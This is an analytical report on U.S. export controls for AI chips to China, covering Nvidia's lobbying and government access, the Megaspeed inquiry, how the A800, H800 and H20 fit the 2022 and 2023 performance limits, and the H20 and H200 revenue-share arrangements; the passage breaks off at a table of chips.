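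The large cloud companies spend the most on lobbying, but they also lobby on content moderation, copyright, privacy and taxes, so their totals are a poor guide to how much they lobby on chips. The same caution applies to AI developers' totals. Anthropic outspent Nvidia in the first half of 2026, but The Next Web lists cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defense procurement as the issues for Anthropic and OpenAI.

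Lobbying spending has kept rising. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 23 percent from the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, well above the $4.42 million in The Next Web's figures. The gap may come from how each count treats fees paid to outside lobbying firms. Nvidia has been a client of at least one such firm since August 2025, according to a filing with the U.S. Senate.

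None of the three tallies from Issue One, The Next Web and POGO includes a small chip designer such as d-Matrix or Tenstorrent, so they can't be used to compare large and small firms directly. Nvidia's annual revenue is well over $100 billion, so the $4.95 million it spent on lobbying in 2025 was less than 0.005 percent of its revenue. A startup with $100 million in revenue would have to spend about 5 percent of it to match that amount. Companies that spend very little on lobbying don't have to report it, so a startup's absence from the disclosures doesn't prove that it never spoke to officials.

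### Trade associations

Trade associations let companies share the cost of lobbying and make requests in the name of a whole industry. In December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* described a nearly $10.5 million effort to persuade federal lawmakers to let the industry keep selling technology to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run it and also helped direct lobbying at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long sat on the board.

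Nvidia may not have paid all of the $10.5 million that the effort cost. Adding that figure to Nvidia's own total could also count some money twice, because a company's reported spending may already include the part of its association dues that pays for lobbying. The association also represents Nvidia's competitors, and a looser rule on sales to China could help several of them. A startup that joins can benefit too. But a board seat gives a large company a say in what the association asks for, and an official who hears from the association can't easily tell which members pushed for a request.

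ICCR (2026), a coalition of shareholders, lists an investor proposal filed that year that urges Nvidia to disclose more about its lobbying.

### Advisory committees and written comments

BIS also gets advice from technical advisory committees, whose members come from government and industry. The Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, for example, deals with computers and related technology. Under BIS's usual terms, industry members come from companies that make a broad range of controlled goods, serve no more than four years in a row and receive no pay. They need security clearances to discuss classified material. The committees hold public sessions, and closed sessions for classified or commercially sensitive matters.

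Before a rule exists, an industry member of an advisory committee can tell officials that a proposed limit would cover the wrong products or that a foreign company already sells something similar. The advice doesn't bind BIS, and the committees were designed to draw on a range of companies. Even so, large companies can more easily spare employees for the unpaid work.

Industry executives also advise the White House. The Revolving Door Project (2026), an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence on government, reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder, belong to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council has no role in licensing, but membership gives executives regular contact with the White House.

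Written comments are the most open channel. Anyone can submit one for free, and BIS normally publishes them, which leaves a dated record of what each company asked for. Companies can ask BIS to withhold business secrets. But a comment on an interim final rule can affect only the next version, and a company with private access may have made the same points months earlier.

### Hiring former officials

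Lobbying reports must list the senior or political government jobs that each lobbyist has held in the past 20 years. Four of the five lobbyists on Nvidia's report for early 2026 had held such jobs. Their former employers included the White House, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative. One was legislative director until October 2023 for Representative Michael McCaul, who at the time chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls.

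Former officials know whom to call and which arguments tend to work inside an agency. Federal ethics law permanently bars them from contacting the government about a specific case they worked on, such as one company's license application, and senior officials usually can't lobby their old department for a year after leaving. But the permanent bar generally doesn't cover broad rules, so someone who helped write a limit on chip performance can lobby to change it once any waiting period is over.

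The lobbyists' backgrounds in Nvidia's filing show what experience the company was paying for, but not whether it changed a decision. Such backgrounds aren't unusual for corporate lobbyists in Washington. A smaller company could hire one such person or share an outside firm with other clients, though sharing would probably get it less of a lobbyist's time.

### Donations

Federal law bars companies from giving their own money to candidates for federal office, but they can fund independent political groups and projects that a president favors, such as Donald Trump's White House ballroom. Nvidia and Apple each committed $25 million to the ballroom, according to a Washington Post report cited in Reuters' *Nvidia, Apple each gave $25 million for Trump's ballroom, Washington Post reports* (October 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed his company's contribution at a Senate hearing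 on December 3, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (2026). Nvidia's gift was about five times what it spent on federal lobbying in all of 2025.

Two days before the Senate hearing, Huang told House investigators that the White House had asked Nvidia for support. He said he didn't know who had made the request, but that it wasn't Trump and, to his knowledge, wasn't Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, noted that Nvidia made the donation shortly before the administration allowed sales of its H200 chip to China (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026).

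The timing is reason to ask whether the gift influenced the decision, but it doesn't prove a trade. In Grossman and Helpman's model, a contribution buys policy because its size depends on what the government does. No public evidence shows that Nvidia attached such a condition, and Apple, which doesn't sell AI accelerators, gave the same amount. The White House's request also raises a different concern, that a company whose sales depend on licenses the government can revoke may feel unable to refuse, even if it expects nothing in return. The tariff studies found that donations to the president's party were associated with more exemptions, which makes favoritism plausible here, but an average over thousands of requests can't show why one company gave.

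### Direct access to the president and the commerce secretary

Huang named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration. According to Mollman, Huang said he spoke with each of them a handful of times over a year. He generally spoke with Trump by phone and usually stepped away from other people to take the calls. Other Nvidia employees were generally present when he met either man in person.

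These contacts leave few records. Huang said he routinely deletes text messages and couldn't recall whether he had deleted any exchanged with Trump or Lutnick. Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee say he has now agreed to preserve his messages with the president and senior officials. Researchers who want to know what he asked for in 2025 may still have to rely on memories, other people's notes and the decisions that followed.

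Teter apparently talked to officials much more often. Sources told CBS News that he spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, multiple times a day. Sometimes officials start the conversation. BIS's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, sent Teter draft security conditions for H200 sales in early 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans' *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

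Some of this contact is hard to avoid, because Nvidia designs most of the chips at issue and officials need to know how the products work, who buys them and what a proposed condition would do. But a small designer with a different view could ask to join the conversation only if it knew about it. Lobbying budgets are a poor guide to this kind of access. Anthropic spent more than Nvidia on lobbying in the first half of 2026, but spending totals don't show which company could reach the president by phone.

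### Contact during an investigation: the Megaspeed case

In 2025 Nvidia contacted officials while they were investigating one of its customers, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Commerce investigators suspected Megaspeed of sending Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to the controls on China, according to *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*, a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post.

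Some of the information about the Megaspeed inquiry comes from official statements and testimony, and some from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) distinguishes the two in a chronology. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the main account from unnamed officials, which appeared in the New York Times.

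| Date | Event | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Commerce opens its inquiry | Joint statement by Commerce and Justice |
| 2025 | Teter raises Megaspeed with Kessler, who directs him to enforcement officials | Teter's testimony, as committee Republicans summarize it |
| August 2025 | Teter emails the investigators and writes that Kessler gave Nvidia permission to contact them | Unnamed officials |
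| August 2025 | The investigators decline a meeting and forward the emails, and Kessler tells them to handle the case by the book | An unnamed Commerce official |
| Later in 2025 | Justice asks Commerce to pause its work, and the case moves to Justice | Unnamed officials |
| October 2025 | Teter directs Nvidia to block sales to Megaspeed | Teter's testimony, as committee Republicans summarize it |
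| November 17, 2026 | The two departments say that Justice is leading a criminal investigation | Joint statement |
| December 1, 2026 | Reuters learns that prosecutors have sent Nvidia subpoenas | One unnamed person |

A Commerce spokesperson said that the department had acted "strictly by the book" and was "aggressively enforcing its rules". Nvidia responded to the news of the subpoenas by saying that it cooperates with all government requests for information. Reuters' source said that prosecutors were treating Nvidia as a witness, not the focus of the investigation. Mollman reports that a Justice Department official told Newsweek the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or Huang.

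The evidence that Nvidia had access is fairly strong. Teter and the unnamed officials both said that he dealt with Kessler before approaching the investigators. It is much less clear that the access changed a decision. Teter testified that the enforcement officials told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation. Commerce paused its inquiry because Justice asked it to, according to Stanciuc's article, although the article's title suggests that Nvidia's approach stopped the inquiry.

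Nvidia's approach may still have affected the case in another way. According to the Times account, some officials saw it as a breach of procedure that could taint the investigation. If that concern led Justice to take over, Nvidia's contact changed the inquiry in a way a company would not want, because Justice can bring criminal charges, while Commerce can only refer a case for prosecution. But the transfer may have had nothing to do with Nvidia.

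A supplier can have good reason to ask about a customer under investigation, since selling to a suspected smuggler could put the supplier in legal danger. Nvidia eventually stopped its sales, though Teter indicated that it may not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia. He also testified that he understood Nvidia executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". Lawmakers are examining whether Huang's personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive influenced the request. The public evidence doesn't show whether a smaller supplier would have received the same introduction from Kessler.

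By December 5, 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges. Huang told House investigators that he didn't know or couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans' *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). According to Mollman, a separate CBS News report accused Lutnick and another senior Commerce official of repeatedly blocking closer scrutiny of foreign firms that may have passed Nvidia chips on to China. Lutnick called the report "fake news". He is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.

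## Did chip designers get performance limits they could design around?

Chip designers twice got limits they could design around. Nvidia built the A800 and H800 to fit the limits BIS set in October 2022. BIS tightened the limits a year later to close that gap, and Nvidia built the H20 to fit the new ones. The evidence that Nvidia got this room in either set of limits by asking for it is weaker. BIS issued the first set two months before Nvidia's recent run of federal lobbying began, and issued the second after Nvidia had asked that there be no new limits.

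### The October 2022 limits

Nvidia learned the approximate performance limits before the public did. On August 26, 2022, the government told the company that it now needed a license to send its A100 and forthcoming H100 to China or Russia, according to an Nvidia securities filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China*. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips.

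BIS published its rule six weeks later. AMD had also received a notice, according to SiliconANGLE (2022), which described AMD's presence in AI chips as more limited. Other designers could learn the gist from Nvidia's filing but had to wait for the exact numbers.

Under the October rule, BIS required a license for a chip only if it met both parts of a test:

- Its inputs and outputs could move at least 600 gigabytes per second in total, not counting traffic to ordinary working memory.
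- It scored at least 4,800 on the measure that BIS now calls TPP.

BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which scores exactly 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion and scores 4,992, just over the limit. Its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second.

The limits covered link speed because developers train large models on many chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave chips idle. Fortune (2023) reported that officials targeted chips with fast links because they were uniquely suited to being networked in data centers and supercomputers.

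But a chip had to exceed both limits to fall under the rule, so a designer could escape it by staying under either one. Nvidia cut the A800's link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and kept the A100's other main specifications the same or nearly the same, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. HotHardware wondered whether Nvidia had left room for a 500-gigabyte-per-second version later. The rule also counted the chip's connection to the server's main processor, so Nvidia had less room than the link speed alone suggests.

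The H800 followed in 2023. AleksandarK's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* described it as having "similar restrictions". Nvidia reduced the link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. It also cut the chip's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulations but very little for AI. For the kinds of arithmetic AI uses, the H800 kept the H100's full score of about 15,800.

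Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that buyers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. It also said production had begun in the third quarter of 2022, so it must have been working on the chip before BIS published the rule or very soon after. Nvidia declined to say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department, according to Reuters reporting carried by The Express Tribune. It may not have needed to, since it already knew from the August notice which two features counted.

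### What companies asked for before the update

By mid-2023, officials had begun to question whether Nvidia's China chips violated the spirit of the rule, and executives heard that a ban was close. The executives also feared limits on other sales, according to *Big chipmakers are lobbying to protect their China business*, a New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today. These were Nvidia's and Intel's sales to subsidiaries of Inspur, a Chinese conglomerate with military ties, and Qualcomm's licensed sales of 4G phone chips to Huawei.

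The chief executives of Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm went to Washington on July 17, 2023. Days before, Leonard and King (2023) reported in *Chipmaker CEOs head to Washington to fight restrictions on selling to China* that the companies didn't expect to stop every new measure. But the companies saw an opening because the White House was trying to improve relations with Beijing, and new limits could hinder that effort.

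Bloomberg's *Chip CEOs Urge US to Study Impact of China Curbs* (2023) reports that the executives asked officials to study the effect of the existing controls and to pause before adding more. Pat Gelsinger of Intel said that without Chinese orders there would be much less need for projects such as Intel's planned factories in Ohio, so losing those orders would put one of President Biden's main industrial policies at risk. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that limiting sales of some of his chips had only made alternatives more popular.

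They also argued that the controls had hardly slowed Chinese AI developers, who bought more of the permitted chips and made up the remaining shortfall with good software. That argument could easily backfire, because an official who wanted the controls to work could take it as a reason to restrict the permitted chips too.

On the same day, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023) called on the administration to impose no further restrictions until it had consulted industry and experts more extensively. The association wanted to know whether the controls were "narrow and clearly defined, consistently applied, and fully coordinated with allies". The three companies had pressed the association to speak out. No member objected to the draft, but several later said it had made them uneasy, because the administration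 had just backed a large subsidy program for the industry.

Officials made no commitments at the July 17 meetings, but National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said that week that further restrictions would follow "deep consultation" with the private sector. While companies lobbied, Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, publicly called for tighter controls on advanced chips.

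The campaign reached beyond the government. Huang met the leaders of think tanks, including the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Word spread in Washington that Nvidia had questioned the work of Gregory Allen, a CSIS researcher who supported the controls. Nvidia denied taking issue with his work. It eventually gave CSIS $65,000, less than 1 percent of the center's annual donations, and Allen kept his job.

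### What BIS changed in October 2023

The new rule dropped the link speed from the test, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a license. That covered both the A800 and the H800. (In one reply to a commenter, BIS wrote that it was keeping the link-speed test. The new control-list entry contains no such test, and the law firm Baker McKenzie also read the rule as removing it.)

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its area. In its summary of the rule, BIS said this limit should "preempt future workarounds". Without it, a designer could have sold the H100's computing power in smaller pieces. If Nvidia had split the H100 into four chips, each with a quarter of the score and area, each would have scored about 3,950, below 4,800, and a buyer could have wired the four together. But each chip's density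 would still have been about 19.4, the same as the H100's and far above the 5.92 that triggers the strictest control at that score.

Chips just below the strictest limits went into a second tier, which exporters could sell under the new Notified Advanced Computing exception. For sales to China, the exporter had to notify BIS first. BIS and the other agencies then had 25 days to decide whether the exporter needed a license. One notice covered all shipments under a purchase order. The exception did not cover sales to military buyers.

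The rules treated gaming chips separately. Otherwise, many would have been restricted because they are small and fast. Nvidia's RTX 4080 gaming card, for example, scores about 3,100 with a density of about 8.2. A data center chip with those numbers would need a license for China, but the gaming card fell outside the entry altogether because its score was below 4,800. The faster RTX 4090, at about 5,300, exceeded that limit, so a seller had to use the notification process or get a license. Nvidia soon offered Chinese gamers the RTX 4090 D, which scores about 4,700.

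BIS said it wanted to keep the new limits from covering more and more chips outside data centers as technology improved. That is sensible, since officials could hardly review sales of ordinary gaming cards one by one. One unnamed commenter had also complained that the United States was restricting sales of consumer technologies worldwide. But the exclusion helps only companies that sell such products, so a startup that makes only data center accelerators gets nothing from it.

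### How the H20 fit under the new limits

The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Nvidia made it from the same large die as the H100, about 814 square millimeters, with much of the computing capacity turned off. Its performance density is therefore 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

At the H20's score of 2,368, the density limit was 3.2, so the entry did not cover the chip. At a score of 2,400, the limit fell to 1.6, which the H20 would have exceeded, putting it in the notification tier. The chip scored 32 points, or 1.3 percent, below that threshold, so Nvidia could sell it to ordinary Chinese customers without a license and without giving BIS 25 days to object.

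The table compares the chips' approximate specifications and shows whether the performance limits required a license for China.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | License | License |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | No license | License |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | License | License |
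| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No license | License |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No license | No license |

The H20 does only 15 percent as much arithmetic as the H100, so it is a poor chip for training large models. But its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads data from its own memory, is about 19 percent higher, and neither version of the limits covered memory bandwidth.

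Memory bandwidth matters a great deal for running a trained model. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip typically has to read all of the model's weights from memory. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, the H20 can read them all about 57 times per second and the H100 about 48 times, so the H20 is faster for a single user. The H20 can do the arithmetic much faster than it can read the weights. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, and the chip can do 296 trillion per second at 8 bits, enough for more than 2,000 tokens per second.

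The H100 regains its lead when a server handles many users at once, because one reading of the weights can then serve all of them. In this simple example the H20 runs out of arithmetic at about 37 users and the H100 at nearly 300. (The calculation leaves out the memory each user's conversation takes up, which would help the H20.)

The H20 had less than half the A800's arithmetic speed, but twice its memory bandwidth and more than twice its link speed.

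### Did industry pressure create the gaps?

The timing suggests that lobbying did not create the 2022 gap. The August notice already used both performance and link speed, and The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, reported that the controls caught Nvidia off guard. BIS did consult its technical advisory committees before it issued the rule. A company could have suggested the link-speed test there, but no public evidence shows that one did.

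Haste explains the gap better. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get the H100, which was about to enter full production. BIS later wrote that it had published the rule quickly, knowing it might have unintended effects, and had since learned that chips outside the 2022 limits could be nearly as good for training AI models. Thea Kendler, a senior BIS official at the time, told The Wire China that her colleagues did the best they could with the information they had, which kept changing. President Biden had also urged his staff to keep the controls narrow, which would favor a test with two conditions over a test with one.

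There is more evidence that industry pressure influenced the 2023 update. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that the companies' campaign had helped delay the update and shorten the list of changes under consideration. Leonard and King reported in July that the new rules were due within weeks, but BIS didn't release them until mid-October. Nvidia could keep selling the A800 and H800 in the meantime. The government also left Qualcomm's Huawei license in place until May 2024 and didn't blacklist Inspur's subsidiaries until March 2025. A Commerce spokesperson said the department chose the timing and scope of its decisions for maximum impact. The White House's efforts to improve relations with Beijing may also have contributed to the delay.

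But the companies lost on the main question. BIS didn't pause, and it ended license-free sales of both of Nvidia's China chips. One person quoted by The Wire China said that the Commerce Department under Secretary Gina Raimondo, the department closest to industry, had proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and that the other three agencies and the White House rejected the idea. Raimondo may have reached that position on her own, since in December 2024 she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand".

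Nvidia also doesn't seem to have negotiated for the limits that the H20 fit under. A former senior Commerce official said the company "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have had more influence over where the line was drawn if it had taken a different approach.

BIS worked with industry on the new limits. It wrote that it had "engaged extensively" with its advisory committees to revise them, and it worked closely with the information systems committee on how to calculate the score. Some of this work was clearly useful, because commenters had complained that the 2022 rule never defined an "operation". But BIS didn't state in the published rule which company proposed what, or whether anyone outside government suggested 2,400 or 3.2.

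The H20 gap most likely arose because officials were concentrating on training. BIS wrote that it had revised the limits "to ensure ICs [integrated circuits, or chips] for AI training are controlled". Arithmetic speed is a reasonable measure for that purpose, but it misses a chip built to run models. Designers can also see from any published limit exactly how fast a chip can be without a license, so some chip just below the line was almost inevitable. Officials probably failed to foresee how well the H20 would run models, rather than doing Nvidia a favor.

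Bargaining with allies explains little about the level of the performance limits. American negotiators were pressing the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking tools, and neither country had a large AI chip designer to protect. The talks may have affected when BIS acted. In 2022 the United States went ahead alone, partly to show the two governments that it was willing to accept losses itself.

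### Who could make a chip for China?

The limits applied to every designer, so Nvidia's rivals could use the same gaps. AMD could no longer sell its MI250 to China in 2022 but believed that its older MI100 was unaffected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*. AMD later offered the MI308, which, like Nvidia's H20, needed no license at first. Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, presented its latest AI chips in Beijing in July 2023, shortly before he went to Washington. China provided about a quarter of Intel's revenue and a fifth of Nvidia's, so both had strong reasons to keep selling there.

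A startup would have found it harder to design around the limits. Nvidia could turn off parts of a chip it already made in large numbers and sell the result to customers who already used its software. It hasn't published what this cost, but the roughly $400 million in quarterly sales it had at risk in August 2022 justified the expense. A startup with only a few million dollars of sales in China might never have earned the money back.

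The density limit also favors companies with big chips, though less obviously. A data center chip with the H20's score stays outside the rule only if its die area is more than 740 square millimeters, close to the largest die chipmakers can print. A startup with a die of 400 square millimeters would have to keep its score below 1,600, about two-thirds of the H20's, or combine several dies in one package at extra cost. BIS had a good security reason for the density limit, so this advantage isn't evidence that Nvidia asked for it.

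Small companies also had more trouble with the rules themselves. One commenter told BIS that many small and medium-sized firms either wouldn't know whether they were complying or would give up lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed with the claim that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but simplified the calculation.

But performance limits hurt the company with the fastest chips most. A startup whose data center chip scored below 1,600 could sell it in China unchanged, while Nvidia had to hold back its best products. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent, according to The Wire China. Compared with controls that had no gaps, the gaps helped Nvidia and AMD keep Chinese customers who might have switched to Huawei or a smaller supplier, but they didn't leave Nvidia better off than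 it would have been without controls.

Designing around a limit is also risky, because officials can change it. Nvidia could sell the A800 without a license for only about a year, and the H800 for less. Nvidia could absorb the loss and build another chip, but a startup that had spent most of its money on a chip for China might not have survived.

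## Who set the terms for selling the H20 and H200 to China?

President Trump decided to allow the H200 sales and set the government's share of the proceeds after bargaining with Jensen Huang. BIS then wrote the conditions, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, asked Nvidia's general counsel to help settle the details. Nvidia took the draft terms to its Chinese customers and passed their edits back to Washington. Nvidia therefore had much more say over these sales than it seems to have had over the performance limits of 2022 and 2023. It has gained little from the sales so far because few of the chips have shipped.

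### The H20 halt and its reversal

In April 2025 the government used an "is informed" letter instead of a new rule to require Nvidia to get a license to ship China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. The 2023 limits had covered neither feature, so the H20 had not needed a license. AMD now also needed a license for its MI308.

Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and had few other places to sell it. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and supply commitments, about 900 times its federal lobbying spending that year. Huang called the write-off "as big as many semiconductor companies" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams Biden's China AI restrictions*). Whatever access Nvidia had in early 2025 did not prevent this loss.

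The administration changed course three months later and assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* reports that Huang announced the news in Beijing and that AMD confirmed the same day that it had approval for the MI308. The reversal thus helped both established designers without giving either an obvious lead.

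The trade talks may explain the timing of the reversal better than Nvidia's lobbying. The reversal did follow a request from Nvidia, since Huang had publicly criticized the controls in May. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied it to a trade agreement in which China would resume exporting rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed.

The promise also did not lead to sales right away. In late September, Huang avoided saying directly whether the government was granting the licenses, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia CEO Mum on Export Licenses, Calls for Fewer Controls* (2025).

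### The 15 percent share and whether it was legal

*Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the U.S. government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, later described a less binding arrangement. He testified that the administration expected the money, but that Nvidia declined to pay without a legal requirement and paid nothing on the small number of H20s it shipped.

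Nvidia had reason to doubt that the government could require the payment. The Constitution bars Congress from taxing goods exported from any state, and a Lawfare podcast noted in August that the arrangement made that month appeared to function as such a tax. The government can charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor tax on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo, which is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a harbor. A 15 percent share of revenue also depends on the value of the goods, and it is hard to see what service it would pay for.

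A second problem is that the Export Control Reform Act bars fees for submitting, processing or considering a license application. The administration could reply that the payment was a condition of the license rather than a fee for the application, or that it was a voluntary agreement. The Constitution's ban on taxing exports "from any State" arguably doesn't cover chips that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in China.

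No court is likely to rule soon on whether the payments are legal. The companies that would pay have the clearest right to sue, but they also want licenses that BIS can revoke without notice. Nvidia did not pay, so it got the benefit of the legal objection without going to court.

Others objected to the policy itself. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, said, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips." If a chip is too dangerous to sell to China, a payment to the Treasury doesn't make it safer. Taking a share of revenue also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

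### How Trump and Huang arrived at 25 percent

The H200 is much more capable than the H20. Its TPP is about 15,800, or 6.7 times the H20's, and its memory bandwidth is 20 percent higher than the H20's. It has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory.

Teter called Huang Nvidia's "ultimate policymaker" and said that Huang decided in December 2025 to seek licenses for the H200. Huang discussed export controls with Trump at the White House on December 3 but wouldn't give specifics (Taipei Times, 2025). He also met members of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees the controls. On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China in exchange for a 25 percent surcharge. He said other American chipmakers were also eligible (Albergotti, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*). That morning, federal prosecutors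 in Texas had publicized a case over the smuggling of $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

The decision came five days after the meeting, so Huang may have influenced it. But officials had discussed whether to allow H200 sales before he arrived, so the meeting may have confirmed a choice Trump was close to making anyway.

The evidence that Huang influenced the price is better, because he described the bargaining himself. He told House investigators on December 1, 2026, that Trump "started at 50 percent". Huang said he suggested 15 percent and accepted 25 when Trump decided on it. Teter, however, testified that Trump had considered 5, 10, 15 and 25 percent, and that Huang told him 25 percent would make the sales unviable, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026), a Reuters report. Both accounts can be partly true if Huang and Trump discussed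 the figure more than once. Huang's account may not be the more reliable one, since The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) described him as largely evasive.

As a rough calculation, suppose an H200 sells for $25,000 and costs Nvidia $7,500 to make. A 50 percent share would give the government $12,500 per chip and leave Nvidia a profit of $5,000. A 25 percent share would give the government $6,250 and leave Nvidia $11,250, more than twice as much. Over 580,000 chips, about the number that BIS later approved, the difference for Nvidia is $3.6 billion. On these assumptions, a 25 percent share would hardly make the sales unviable, though it could hurt if Nvidia had to cut its price to compete with Huawei, its main Chinese rival.

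Huang called the chance to sell in China "a big gift for us" and valued the market Nvidia had left at about $100 billion a year. He also said Nvidia would pay the same 25 percent share on its newer Blackwell chips if the government allowed those sales and asked for it.

### How the surcharge became a tariff

In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, which let it collect the money while avoiding some of the legal trouble. It imposed the tariff under Section 232, the national security provision it had earlier used for steel. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff had the same performance thresholds as the new export policy.

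The two measures work together. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia would normally have no reason to send chips for Chinese buyers through the United States. But BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, so the chips enter the country, where the importer pays the tariff, before going on to China. The detour also lets customs and Commerce inspectors check the shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*. The administration exempted chips meant for American data centers, so the tariff falls mainly on chips passing through.

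The Constitution allows taxes on imports, so the government's legal position is stronger. A challenger could still argue that a tax aimed at goods on their way abroad is an export tax in substance. Section 232 also requires the government to find that these imports threaten national security, which is an odd claim when the chips don't stay in the country. And a tariff is a percentage of the declared import value, which may differ from what the Chinese customer pays, so the government's share of revenue may not be exactly 25 percent.

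### What BIS required in January 2026

In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security presented its January rule as following from the president's December announcement. Agency staff were therefore working out how to allow sales that the president had already decided to allow.

To get case-by-case review, an exporter must show that the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also meet several other conditions, which BIS set out in the rule:

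- **American supply.** The promise not to delay American orders covers all of the company's advanced chips, not only the one it exports. Exports also must not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume.** BIS measures the 50 percent cap in total computing power and counts American shipments of the same product since launch.
- **Testing.** The independent laboratory can check a sample from each shipment instead of every chip. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.
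- **Customers.** The exporter must describe how the buyer screens its own customers and protects its site. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote users in China (including Macau) and six other countries.
- **Trained models.** A buyer that rents out the chips may not transfer the weights of models trained on them to an undisclosed user without permission from BIS.

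How strict these conditions are depends on how officials read them. TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips with closely related processes, and American customers have wanted more Blackwell chips than Nvidia could supply. If officials read the foundry condition strictly, then, almost any new H200 for China diverts capacity, but if they read it loosely, Nvidia could satisfy BIS by showing that it had reserved enough capacity for both.

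The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, thought the rule raised immediate questions about "enforceability and intent". Its paper *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described the change as a sign that officials were willing to replace strict exclusion with managed access.

### Which chips fit under the ceilings?

The limits aren't written for one company, and several designers have chips that fall below them. The table uses the approximate dense speeds that the makers advertise.

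| Chip | Designer | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both ceilings? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | Nvidia | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
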